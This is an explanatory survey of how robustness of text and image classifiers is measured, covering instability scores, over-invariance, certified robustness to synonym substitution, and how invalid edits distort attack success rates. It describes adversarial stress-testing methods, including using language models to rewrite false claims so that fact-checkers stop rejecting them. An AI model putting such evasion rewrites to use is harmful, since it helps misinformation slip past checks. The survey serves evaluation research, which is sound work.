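3. Four online workers judge whether the edit follows the instructions and reads fluently. Most kinds of edit had 70% to 90% of their items accepted, but changes to word endings had only 50%.
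4. Workers label the edited text without knowing the original's label. They can answer "neutral" or "not sure", in which case the item goes.

The human checks cost €7,233 and left about 100 items for each kind of edit in each task, or 1,700 per task. For two further tasks, school mathematics and following instructions, the researchers used 13 kinds of edit that had proved reliable and checked the items themselves.

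Adding one word to a mathematics problem can change its answer, so the edited problem needs a new label. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the question is how many students are not on the team. The answer is 17. GPT-4o inserted "not", so that those fractions described the students who are *not* on the team, and the answer became 7. The researchers rejected another edit, which changed three "blue birds" to "sprat birds", because nobody could then tell how many birds were blue.

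Otmakhova and colleagues measure instability with a score $U$. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the model answers original $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $m_i$ be the same for the edited version, judged by its own label. Then

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|.$$

$U$ is the percentage of items whose correctness changes, in either direction. If 12 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points, but $U$ is 19. The researchers count improvements because a model that succeeds only after a rewording must be relying on how the text is phrased.

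That is a good reason when the edit shouldn't matter, but a less convincing one when the edit changes the correct answer, since the new question may be easier. $U$ also ignores items that the model gets wrong both times, so a model that is always wrong scores zero, the best possible score.

In the earlier notation, $U$ is $a+b-2c$, as a percentage. BERT's $U$ on the expert-edited film reviews would therefore be about 22.

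These are the average scores by kind of edit. The first four columns average over eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, and the last two over five large language models:

| Edit | Sentiment | Coreference | Dialogue contradiction | Finding names | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
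| Punctuation | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Word endings | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Compound words | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | – | – |
| Active to passive | 6.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Swapped roles ("Bill sued Bob") | 5.7 | 21.9 | 13.7 | 9.3 | – | – |
| Added "and" or "or" phrase | 2.1 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Synonyms and related words | 4.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
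| Negation | 19.1 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Linking words | 4.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Added opinion word | 14.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Casual style | 5.5 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Old-fashioned words | 3.5 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Names from other regions | 6.0 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Shorter or longer text | 3.0 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

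Negation causes the most instability in four of the six tasks. In coreference, where the model decides which person a pronoun refers to, only changing active sentences to passive causes more. Negation hardly matters for finding names. The damage from other edits depends just as much on the task. For example, capital letters help a model identify names but are irrelevant to classifying most film reviews.

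The $U$ of 25.8 for names from other regions is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy. In most of the cases where correctness changed, the new names were easier for the models to identify than the old ones.

When negations were added to sentiment reviews, the correct label changed in about 53% of them and stayed the same in the rest, since adding a "not" somewhere doesn't always reverse a verdict. A classifier that ignored every negation would have a $U$ of about 53, and one that always switched its answer would have a $U$ of about 47. The average of 19.1 is far better than either, but readers can't tell from it whether the remaining mistakes come from switching too rarely or too often. Separate scores for the reviews whose label changed and those whose label didn't would show this.

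Added opinion words come next for sentiment, at 14.1, but the models may not always be at fault. An extra opinion can change the overall sentiment of a mixed review, and the paper reports a label-change rate for sentiment only for negation. If such a review kept its old label, a model that read it correctly would be marked wrong.

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes to wording and meaning are generally harder for models than damage such as misspelling. This holds for the amounts of change they used, since a spelling edit alters a letter or two while a change of style can rewrite the sentence. In *Brittlebench*, however, typing errors and similar damage lowered scores more than paraphrases did.

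Larger models helped with only some edits. In school mathematics, the smallest Llama 3.1 model had a $U$ of 10 for spelling and 22 for negation. A model about nine times as large scored 2 and 17, and one about fifty times as large scored 2 and 18. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect did not consistently help either.

Some instability may come from the models' settings rather than from the edits. The researchers ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at a setting that makes answers partly random, so either model might answer the same text differently on a second attempt. Running both models twice on the original texts would have measured this. The randomness could account for some of DeepSeek's high average of 13.0 in finding names, compared with 6.4 to 7.5 for three models that ran without it.

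Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the newest models in the study, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Progress within the study was uneven. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score for negation fell from 15 to 7 in school mathematics but stayed at 16.7 in sentiment.

All five large language models scored between 15.6 and 17.7 on negated film reviews, a remarkably narrow range for such different systems. They may share a real weakness, but some of their errors could also come from the same few doubtful labels, since the reported agreement among the people who labelled these reviews was 84%. A tester could check by reading the reviews that all five models got wrong, using the edited texts and the tool for comparing answers that the researchers have published.

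## Finding models that ignore changes of meaning

A classifier is over-invariant if it keeps the same prediction when the input has changed enough to require a different one. For example, it might label both "The acting is superb" and "The acting is wooden" positive. A benchmark made only of typing errors and synonyms can't detect this fault, because these edits aren't meant to change the correct label. Even a classifier that always predicts "positive" has an attack success rate of zero on this kind of benchmark.

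Measuring accuracy on ordinary reviews would catch that classifier, but it might miss one that ignores only certain words, as BERT's results on negation showed. High confidence also doesn't show that a model responds to changes of meaning. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched for changes to a question after which a model wrongly gives the same answer with even higher probability.

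Contrast sets and *FLUKE* can reveal over-invariance because they include edits that change the correct label. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the two kinds of error separately, for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. If $s(I,c)$ is the score for image $I$ and caption $c$, the invariance error is the average of

$$|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|$$

over paraphrases $c'$. The positive rate is the share of false captions $c^\dagger$, made by changing an object, colour or number, for which $s(I,c)>s(I,c^\dagger)$. A model that gives every caption the same score has a perfect invariance error of zero, but its positive rate is also zero, the worst possible.

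### Turning one digit into another

The clearest demonstration of over-invariance comes from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, until people saw a different digit. They stayed within limits that earlier work had treated as safe. One limits how many pixels change, and the other limits how much any pixel's value can change on a scale from 0 to 1.

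Their program started with a test image, such as an 8, and compared it with training images of other digits, which it rotated and shifted slightly to improve the match. If the closest match was a 3, the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of them into the 8, looking for the smallest change that would make it a 3. A similar procedure worked for the second limit. The program never used the classifiers under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

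Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (about 26 on average in the successful cases) | 55% |
| Every pixel within 0.3 of its old value, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by hand | 26% |
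| Every pixel within 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, by hand | 88% |

On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label, so careless answers can't explain these changes.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test images, it would still give the original label after any pixel changes within the 0.4 limit. On the program's 100 images for that limit, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time.

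A classifier that kept every original label would get these last two scores, since people had changed 37% and 88% of the labels. The network therefore seems to have missed nearly all the changes. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to the original labels.

An ordinary, undefended network did better, though not well. It matched people's new labels on 80% of the relabelled images with few changed pixels, compared with 27% to 58% for five networks built to resist attacks. At the 0.4 limit it scored 51%, and the others scored 8% to 27%. Each group contains only a few dozen images, so small differences between the defended networks mean little. A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports the general pattern. As they trained networks to withstand larger pixel changes, the networks matched people's labels on the relabelled digits less often.

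### Why a fixed distance causes errors

Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to $x$. For an image with label $y$, the smallest alteration that changes the label to another valid one has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert:\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},$$

where $\bot$ means that people can't recognise a digit at all. If training makes a classifier give the same answer everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ that is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier must be wrong about the nearest image of another class. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids that forced error but gives no protection against harmless alterations that lie further away.

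The same thing happens in text if distance is the number of changed words. "The acting is bad" is one word away from "The acting is good", while "The performances are good" is two words away and is also positive. If a classifier labels "The acting is good" correctly and has to keep its answer after any one-word change, it must get "The acting is bad" wrong. The requirement doesn't cover the harmless two-word change.

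This dilemma applies to the training goal, not to classifiers in general. A perfect classifier would make neither error, because it would change its prediction exactly where people do. A perfect distance would also avoid the dilemma, because it would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a tester with the distance and one labelled example of each class could label any new input by finding the nearest example.

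An over-invariant network can do well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. One feature, $x_1$, is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ and determines the true class. Another, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and happens to agree with the class in about 95% of the collected data. Noise of up to 0.99 per feature can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore scores about 95% under this noise, even though it ignores $x_1$, which determines the true class.

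A sentiment classifier could similarly treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review, as the simpler classifiers in Kaushik's study may have done. It would look robust when words were replaced with synonyms, but it would fail to notice when the reviewer's verdict was reversed.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large alterations. Later work found signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks and predicts that scaling up will never raise it much above 90%. In a small human study, people's estimated accuracy also levelled off near 90%, because some of the attacks produced images that no longer fitted their labels. A score of 100% on that test would therefore be a sign of over-invariance.

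### Guarantees over sets of synonyms

A guarantee for text usually covers a list of permitted substitutes for each word. A typical IMDB review has about $10^{31}$ combinations of substitutes, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* computes a guarantee without trying them all. The method, interval bound propagation, represents each word and its substitutes by the lowest and highest value in each coordinate of their word vectors, then calculates the lowest and highest values each layer of the network could produce. If even the worst possible output gives the right label, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

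Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word in a sentence and labels the sentence "positive" if the total is above zero. In "The acting is superb", suppose "superb" and its substitutes score between 2 and 4, "acting" and its substitutes score between −0.5 and 0.5, and the other words score zero. The total is then between 1.5 and 4.5, so the classifier labels the sentence "positive" whichever substitutes are used.

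If "overblown", with a score of −2, is added to the list for "superb", the lowest total falls to −2.5 and the guarantee fails. Training can restore the guarantee by raising the score of "overblown" above 0.5. But the classifier, which had correctly called "The acting is overblown" negative, is then guaranteed to call it positive because of one wrong word in the list.

With this kind of training, the best IMDB classifier in the paper had a guaranteed accuracy of 74.2% over all permitted substitutions. A search for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures. The same kind of network scored 7.9% under attack after ordinary training and 35.2% after training on randomly substituted examples. Checking the guarantee on 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours. Training for the guarantee lowered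 accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

It is harder to say how often the lists contain a wrong word. They come from an earlier attack whose developers had people check a sample of its output. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, readers confirmed the labels of 86% of IMDB reviews after a successful genetic attack of this type. That is a good rate for an attack, but a fair number of certified predictions could still be mistakes.

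Even good lists cause problems when they overlap. The researchers considered treating each word as identical to its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on. This would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They avoided this by measuring every substitution from the original word. But if a classifier's prediction stayed the same under the permitted substitutions for every possible text, it would also have to stay the same along the whole chain from "excellent" to "terrible". A useful classifier has to change its prediction somewhere along that chain, so its prediction can't be guaranteed to stay the same for the texts on either side of the change.

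Some methods certify regions of vectors instead of lists of words, so it is harder to know what their guarantees cover. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a program that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A certified region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" might also contain "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. The classifier would be certain to misclassify the second question. Other regions contain hardly any real sentences, so a guarantee over them is of little practical use. Casadio and colleagues recommend measuring both problems and reporting them alongside the share of regions certified.

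Later methods score higher but still depend on the lists. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports guaranteed accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. It found interval bounds unusable for BERT because they widen too much in deep networks. It also criticises SAFER, another certified method, for linking many unrelated words, and reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text falls from 96% to 82% as robustness increases.

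### Should robustness mean following linguistic rules?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers borrowed their definition of robustness from work on images, and that it suits language poorly. A robustness guarantee for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller". It may also cover a word substitution that reverses the review's verdict. They propose "semantic robustness", which measures whether a classifier can handle a linguistic phenomenon such as negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm.

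A linguistic rule $R$ turns a text $s$ into a set of new texts $S'$, each with its own correct label. An idealised judge, the oracle, rejects texts that don't fit the task, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews. If $p$ is the classifier's performance on the task (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) and $p'$ its performance on the new texts, the classifier is semantically robust to the rule when

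$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[p']\ge p-\tau$$

for some small tolerance $\tau$. With $p=0.8$ and $\tau=0.05$, performance on negated reviews would have to be at least 0.75. An over-invariant classifier can fail this test because the correct label may change. But a classifier no better than guessing passes automatically, so testers have to report $p$ as well.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks that scored about 90% on SST2 but only 40% to 48% on negated sentences made from templates. Training some of them with interval bounds left accuracy on negation between 39% and 42% for one design and raised it from 38% to at most 50% for another, which is no better than guessing.

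This supports the claim that classical robustness doesn't teach a network to handle negation, but it is only weak evidence that such robustness does harm. On mixed sentiment, the first design fell from 47% to below 30% on the template sentences, but rose from 70% to between 71% and 72% on sentences from an existing dataset. The networks were also robust only within distances of 0.001 or 0.01, in a space of word vectors about 3.17 across. Regions that small may contain no other words. If so, the networks weren't robust to synonyms either.

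The templates also have problems. One produces sentences like "This comedy movie is not extremely bad" and labels them positive, though many readers would call that faint praise at best. But BERT scored 79% on the negation templates, so the labels can't all be unreasonable.

The classical definition has practical advantages. Once a tester has fixed the permitted alterations, a program can search them without anyone writing new labels, and a certificate can cover every case. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes such a certificate as proof that no perturbation "under the specification" can change the prediction. The proof is valuable when the specification is sound, as with a list of misspellings that people have checked.

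La Malfa and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that semantic robustness is harder to implement, because it needs templates or human judges and algorithms still had trouble negating sentences reliably. Their formula averages over the new texts, while classical robustness to word substitutions requires the right answer on every one, so the classical definition isn't quite the special case they present it as. A benchmark therefore needs worst-case tests for alterations known to preserve the label, and tests with new labels for those that may change it.

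### Reviews without nouns

Some classifiers stay accurate on text that hardly makes sense. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, deleted every word of a given class, such as all nouns or all verbs, from the tasks in GLUE. These are some of the scores for RoBERTa after training on the original text:

| Task | Original text | Without nouns | Without verbs |
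|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 94.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.6 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 90.1 | 56.1 | 85.5 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 64.1 | 17.8 | 4.3 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the last two give correlations with the correct answers, multiplied by 100.

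Talman and colleagues conclude that most of these tasks don't require a model to understand whole sentences. This seems right about the sentiment task, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa is over-invariant. In one of their examples, "An unclassifiably awful study in self - and audience-abuse" becomes "an unclassifiably awful in - and". A person would still call that negative, so keeping the prediction is correct.

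They also checked which clues remained. Of the 761 noun-free reviews that RoBERTa got right, a simple list of positive and negative words gave the correct sentiment for 383. After they deleted adjectives too, RoBERTa still got 672 right, but the word list gave the correct sentiment for only 125 of these. For the other 547, RoBERTa may have used clues that the list missed, such as adverbs and sentence structure, or patterns peculiar to the dataset. Asking people to label the same fragments would help separate these explanations. If people did no better than guessing on the fragments RoBERTa got right, it would probably be relying on patterns in the dataset.

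The large drops are also hard to interpret. Deleting the verbs from an acceptable English sentence usually makes it unacceptable, so most "acceptable" labels in CoLA are wrong after the deletion. A model that correctly rejected all the fragments would get a correlation of about zero. RoBERTa's 4.3 is close to that, so it may mean that RoBERTa correctly rejected the fragments. A high score would have been a sign of over-invariance.

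### Training against both errors

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether training a text classifier to ignore synonyms makes it ignore antonyms too. They used MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions are duplicates. After they changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of two duplicate questions about analog and digital systems, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

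Their synonym attack succeeds when the prediction changes, and their antonym attack succeeds when it stays the same. They compared ordinary training with two existing defences, SAFER and A2T, and with their own method. These are the results on MNLI:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
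| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near neighbours during training, made both models much harder to fool with synonyms and easier to fool with antonyms. It would have ranked first in a test that used only synonyms.

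The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks with hardly any change in the antonym results, and for BERT on QQP it also reduced the success of antonym attacks, from 44.9% to 36.3%. The choice of neighbours may explain part of SAFER's result. Chen and colleagues took the neighbours from GloVe, a word embedding without counter-fitting, so SAFER may have trained the models directly to ignore some antonyms. Repeating the experiment with a cleaner list of synonyms would show how much of the trade-off remains.

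The balanced method trains on both kinds of edit. For each text $x$, it generates a version $\tilde{x}_f$ with synonyms and a version $\tilde{x}_o$ with an antonym, and one form of it adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde{x}_f)+m-d(x,\tilde{x}_o)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations. The penalty disappears once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin $m$. On MNLI this cut the success of antonym attacks by about 40%, with little change in ordinary accuracy, but it protected less well against synonyms than SAFER did.

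It is harder to tell whether the models learned to read more carefully. The antonyms in training and testing both came from WordNet, so a model could learn that WordNet antonyms usually change the answer. That rule fails in an example from Chen and colleagues, where changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't affect whether it follows that "we should have some outdoor activities". Chen and colleagues left out examples with the labels that antonyms were least likely to change, but didn't have people label the remaining edits, so the model may have been right to keep its prediction in some of the attacks they counted as successful.

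### Small edits to programming and arithmetic problems

Two recent studies looked for over-invariance in the answers that large language models generate, rather than in classification. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave 50 programming exercises to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered each exercise in up to ten cumulative steps by deleting words, replacing ordinary terms with obscure ones, or swapping a crucial word, such as "max" for "min".

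Ismailov and Asanova report that after the heaviest deletion, which they describe as 90% of the text, the programs still passed the original tests in about 85% of cases. They count a program as adapting to the new task if it fails the original tests, and only 54% did so when a crucial word had changed. They conclude that models often ignore both noise and changes of meaning.

The deletion result is less alarming than it sounds, because solving the exercise is sensible if the prompt still contains enough information to identify it. By one description in the paper, each step removed 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% after ten steps ($0.9^{10}$). The prompt also kept the function's name, which often reveals the task. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral word, the typical pass rate after the heaviest deletion fell to 65%.

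The 54% is the more relevant figure, but it doesn't measure correct adaptation. A program can fail the original tests because it solves the new task or because it is wrong, and the models had already failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered exercises. A program could also pass them and still be right if the edit hadn't changed the required output. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge this and recommend new tests for each altered exercise. Without new tests, the experiment has the same weakness as a text benchmark that reuses the original labels.

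Edits that introduce obscure terms are even harder to judge. One exercise asked for the number of segments of "non-space characters" in a string, and an edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", the units of sound in speech. The models kept counting pieces of text between spaces. Many programmers would probably do the same and assume the writer had made a mistake.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, examined edits after which the right response is to point out that a question has no answer. The study made 4,473 altered versions of 100 school arithmetic problems, 389 of them unanswerable. For four models, these are the shares of unanswerable problems that each model recognised:

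| Why the problem has no answer | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites invented evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It refers to something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for the fourth |

When a problem had impossible premises, the models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. One of them, o4-mini, scored between 96% and 99% on paraphrases, typing errors and format changes when Golsefid gave more weight to larger alterations. A benchmark with only those edits would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

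The phi4-mini model detected 47% of the impossible premises despite being the weakest at ordinary arithmetic, so general ability doesn't explain the differences. The prompt may explain some of the failures, because it instructed every model to return a final numerical answer, which discourages objections. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, also scored the responses. Golsefid recommends checking a sample of its scores against human judgements. Repeating the test with a prompt that allows "no answer" as a response would also help, because the present results can't distinguish a model that failed to detect the impossibility from one that detected it but followed the instruction anyway.

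## Calculating and interpreting the robustness score

Most robustness scores for text measure accuracy on altered items, using the labels of the original items. When the alterations make some of those labels wrong, the score counts two kinds of answers as correct: right answers on items whose label still holds, and wrong answers on items whose label changed. For a task with two classes, a short formula separates the two.

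### What measured accuracy consists of

Let $v$ be the validity rate. Let $a$ be the classifier's true accuracy on items whose label stayed correct, and $b$ its true accuracy on items whose correct label changed. On the unchanged items, it matches the inherited label whenever it is right. On the changed items, the inherited label is the wrong one of the two, so it matches only when it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-b$. Measured accuracy is therefore

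$$A=va+(1-v)(1-b),$$

while true accuracy is

$$T=va+(1-v)b.$$

A perfect classifier has $a=b=1$ and scores $v$. To score 100%, a classifier would have to get every changed item wrong.

Suppose that $v$ is 80%, and compare a responsive classifier, which usually notices when an edit reverses the verdict, with a rigid one, which seldom does:

| Classifier | Accuracy where the label was kept ($a$) | Accuracy where it changed ($b$) | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
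|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 95% | 90% | 78% | 94% |
| Rigid | 97% | 10% | 95.6% | 79.6% |

The rigid classifier looks 17.6 points better and is really 14.4 points worse. If it leads by $\Delta a$ on the unchanged items and trails by $\Delta b$ on the changed ones, inherited labels reverse the ranking whenever

$$(1-v)\,\Delta b>v\,\Delta a.$$

With these two classifiers, that happens at any validity rate below about 97.6%, so one wrong label in 40 is enough. The example is extreme, since few pairs of classifiers differ by 80 points on any set of items. If they differed by 10 points on the changed items and 2 on the unchanged ones, the validity rate would have to fall below 83% for the same thing to happen. The label checks in the Dyrmishi study suggest that some word-substitution attacks produce rates that low.

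Ordinary test sets have far fewer wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten datasets, and finds that correcting them did not change the benchmark rankings. It also describes a case in which ResNet-18 outperformed the larger NASNet only after the labels were corrected. Such reversals are probably a much bigger danger in tests built from word substitutions than in ordinary ones.

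Knowing $A$ and $v$ isn't enough to recover true accuracy, because

$$T=A-(1-v)+2(1-v)b,$$

and $b$ is unknown. At a validity rate of 80%, a measured accuracy of 78% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 98%. A very high score is more informative. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $b$ can't exceed $(1-A)/(1-v)$, which for the rigid classifier's 95.6% is 22%. Any score above the validity rate means that the classifier kept its old answer on some items where it should have changed it.

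With more than two classes, a classifier can be wrong about a changed item without returning the inherited label. The term $1-b$ is then replaced by the share of changed items on which the classifier returns that label. Items that readers find unclear belong in neither group, and the tester should remove them before calculating anything.

### A search for failures also finds wrong labels

Suppose a search tries one edit on each of 100 reviews that a classifier labels correctly. Ten of the edits reverse the review's verdict, and the classifier changes its prediction for nine of those. The other 90 edits preserve the verdict, but three of them cause an error. The search counts all 12 changed predictions as successes because they no longer match the original labels, even though nine of them are correct. The validity rate, which is the share of edits that preserve the verdict, is 90% for all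 the edits but only 25% for the successes.

In the notation above, the invalid share of the successes is

$$\frac{(1-v)b}{(1-v)b+v(1-a)}.$$

A better classifier has a higher $b$, so it changes its prediction on more of the invalid items, and a higher $a$, so it makes fewer real mistakes. Both raise the share of recorded successes that are invalid. Suppose a weaker classifier changes its prediction on five of the ten reversals and errs on 27 of the other 90 edits. The search records 32 successes, of which 5, or 16%, are invalid. Against a perfect classifier, it records ten, all invalid. Real mistakes fall from 27 to 3 to 0 across the three classifiers, while recorded successes fall only from 32 to 12 to 10.

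The best measurements of this effect come from photographs that were mislabelled to begin with, where the arithmetic is the same. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses ImageNet's validation images, which people have relabelled twice. By one of the relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 missed, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers tested missed.

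Guo explains the increase with a simple identity. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, $f$ the share of all images that survive the selection, and $c$ the share of the mislabelled images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

With all 66 classifiers, $f$ is 3.8%, so $c$ must be about 21%. By the same calculation, fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived.

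On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of labels disagree with the most common human answer, and the best classifier Guo used also misclassified 0.8% of the images. One of the strictest selections left 13 images, seven of them mislabelled. Guo suggests that wrong labels become common so quickly there because good classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labelled image.

Invalid images may make up a larger share of the measured failures when an image classifier is more robust. A better classifier makes fewer real mistakes, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* cites evidence that images made to fool a more robust network also fool people more easily. The paper's best network failed on 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified those images, and by their answers 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network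 and most of the people chose the same label instead of the original one, presumably because the image now showed something else.

Some of the remaining failures may still be real mistakes by the model. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned the items in fifteen benchmarks and found that leading language models still failed some elementary arithmetic problems. They argue that wrong labels had been hiding such failures, since nobody can tell a few real mistakes from a similar number of labelling errors without reading the items.

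### Counting only the valid successes

A tester can ask people or a program to check whether each successful rewrite is valid, then divide the number of valid ones by the same number of originals as before. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for automatic fact checkers. It used two language models to rewrite false claims so that a checker would stop rejecting them. One claim dated a film to 2010, although the evidence gave 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the year as 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. This counted as a success by the usual measure, even though the rewrite no longer contained the false date.

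When Mistral-7B removed or weakened details, its attacks on a checker based on Gemma-7B succeeded for 294 of 375 claims (78.40%), but only one of those successes (0.27% of all claims) kept the original false claim. Counting only valid successes also reversed the ranking of two rewriting models. With complex rewrites against a BERT checker, Mistral-7B had a higher success rate than GPT-4.1 before the validity check (90.03% to 57.10%) but a lower one after it (15.11% to 51.66%).

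Herel and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of TextFooler on short film reviews. The version with the usual sentence encoder had a higher raw success rate than the version with their own encoder (96.4% against 89.0%), but a lower success rate once people had judged the meaning (41.5% against 61.4%).

The *AtomEval* figures also contain some error. An automatic check decided which rewrites were valid, and it agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 400 pairs. The check requires a rewrite to keep the original false claim. A rewrite that replaces one false date with another fails, even though fact-checkers should still reject it, so Cen and colleagues may have discarded some real mistakes by the fact-checkers.

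Invalid successes can also hide valid ones, because most searches stop at the first success and so never test whether a valid alteration would have worked too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* drops its 727 invalid images, which raises its network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of the remaining 9,273). But the network might also have failed on valid alterations of the same 727 photographs. The score should stay at 73.71% if the network would have failed on all of them, and rise to 80.98% if it would have failed on none.

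Relabeling has to fix answers wrongly marked correct as well as answers wrongly marked incorrect. Guo rescored classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Accepting the classes that people saw in each image, in addition to the original label, raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that contained any ImageNet class, accepting *only* the classes that people saw raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%. This stricter scoring changed a quarter of the classifier's errors to successes, but it also changed 13% of its successes to errors because the classifier had named things that weren't in the images.

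### Drops, consistency and attack success

Even with correct labels, testers have to choose how to express the damage. The usual measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | Clean accuracy minus accuracy on altered items | How many more mistakes per 100 inputs does this noise cause? |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop divided by clean accuracy | What fraction of its clean accuracy does the classifier lose? |
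| Consistency | Share of items with the same answer before and after | How often does the noise leave the answer alone, right or wrong? |
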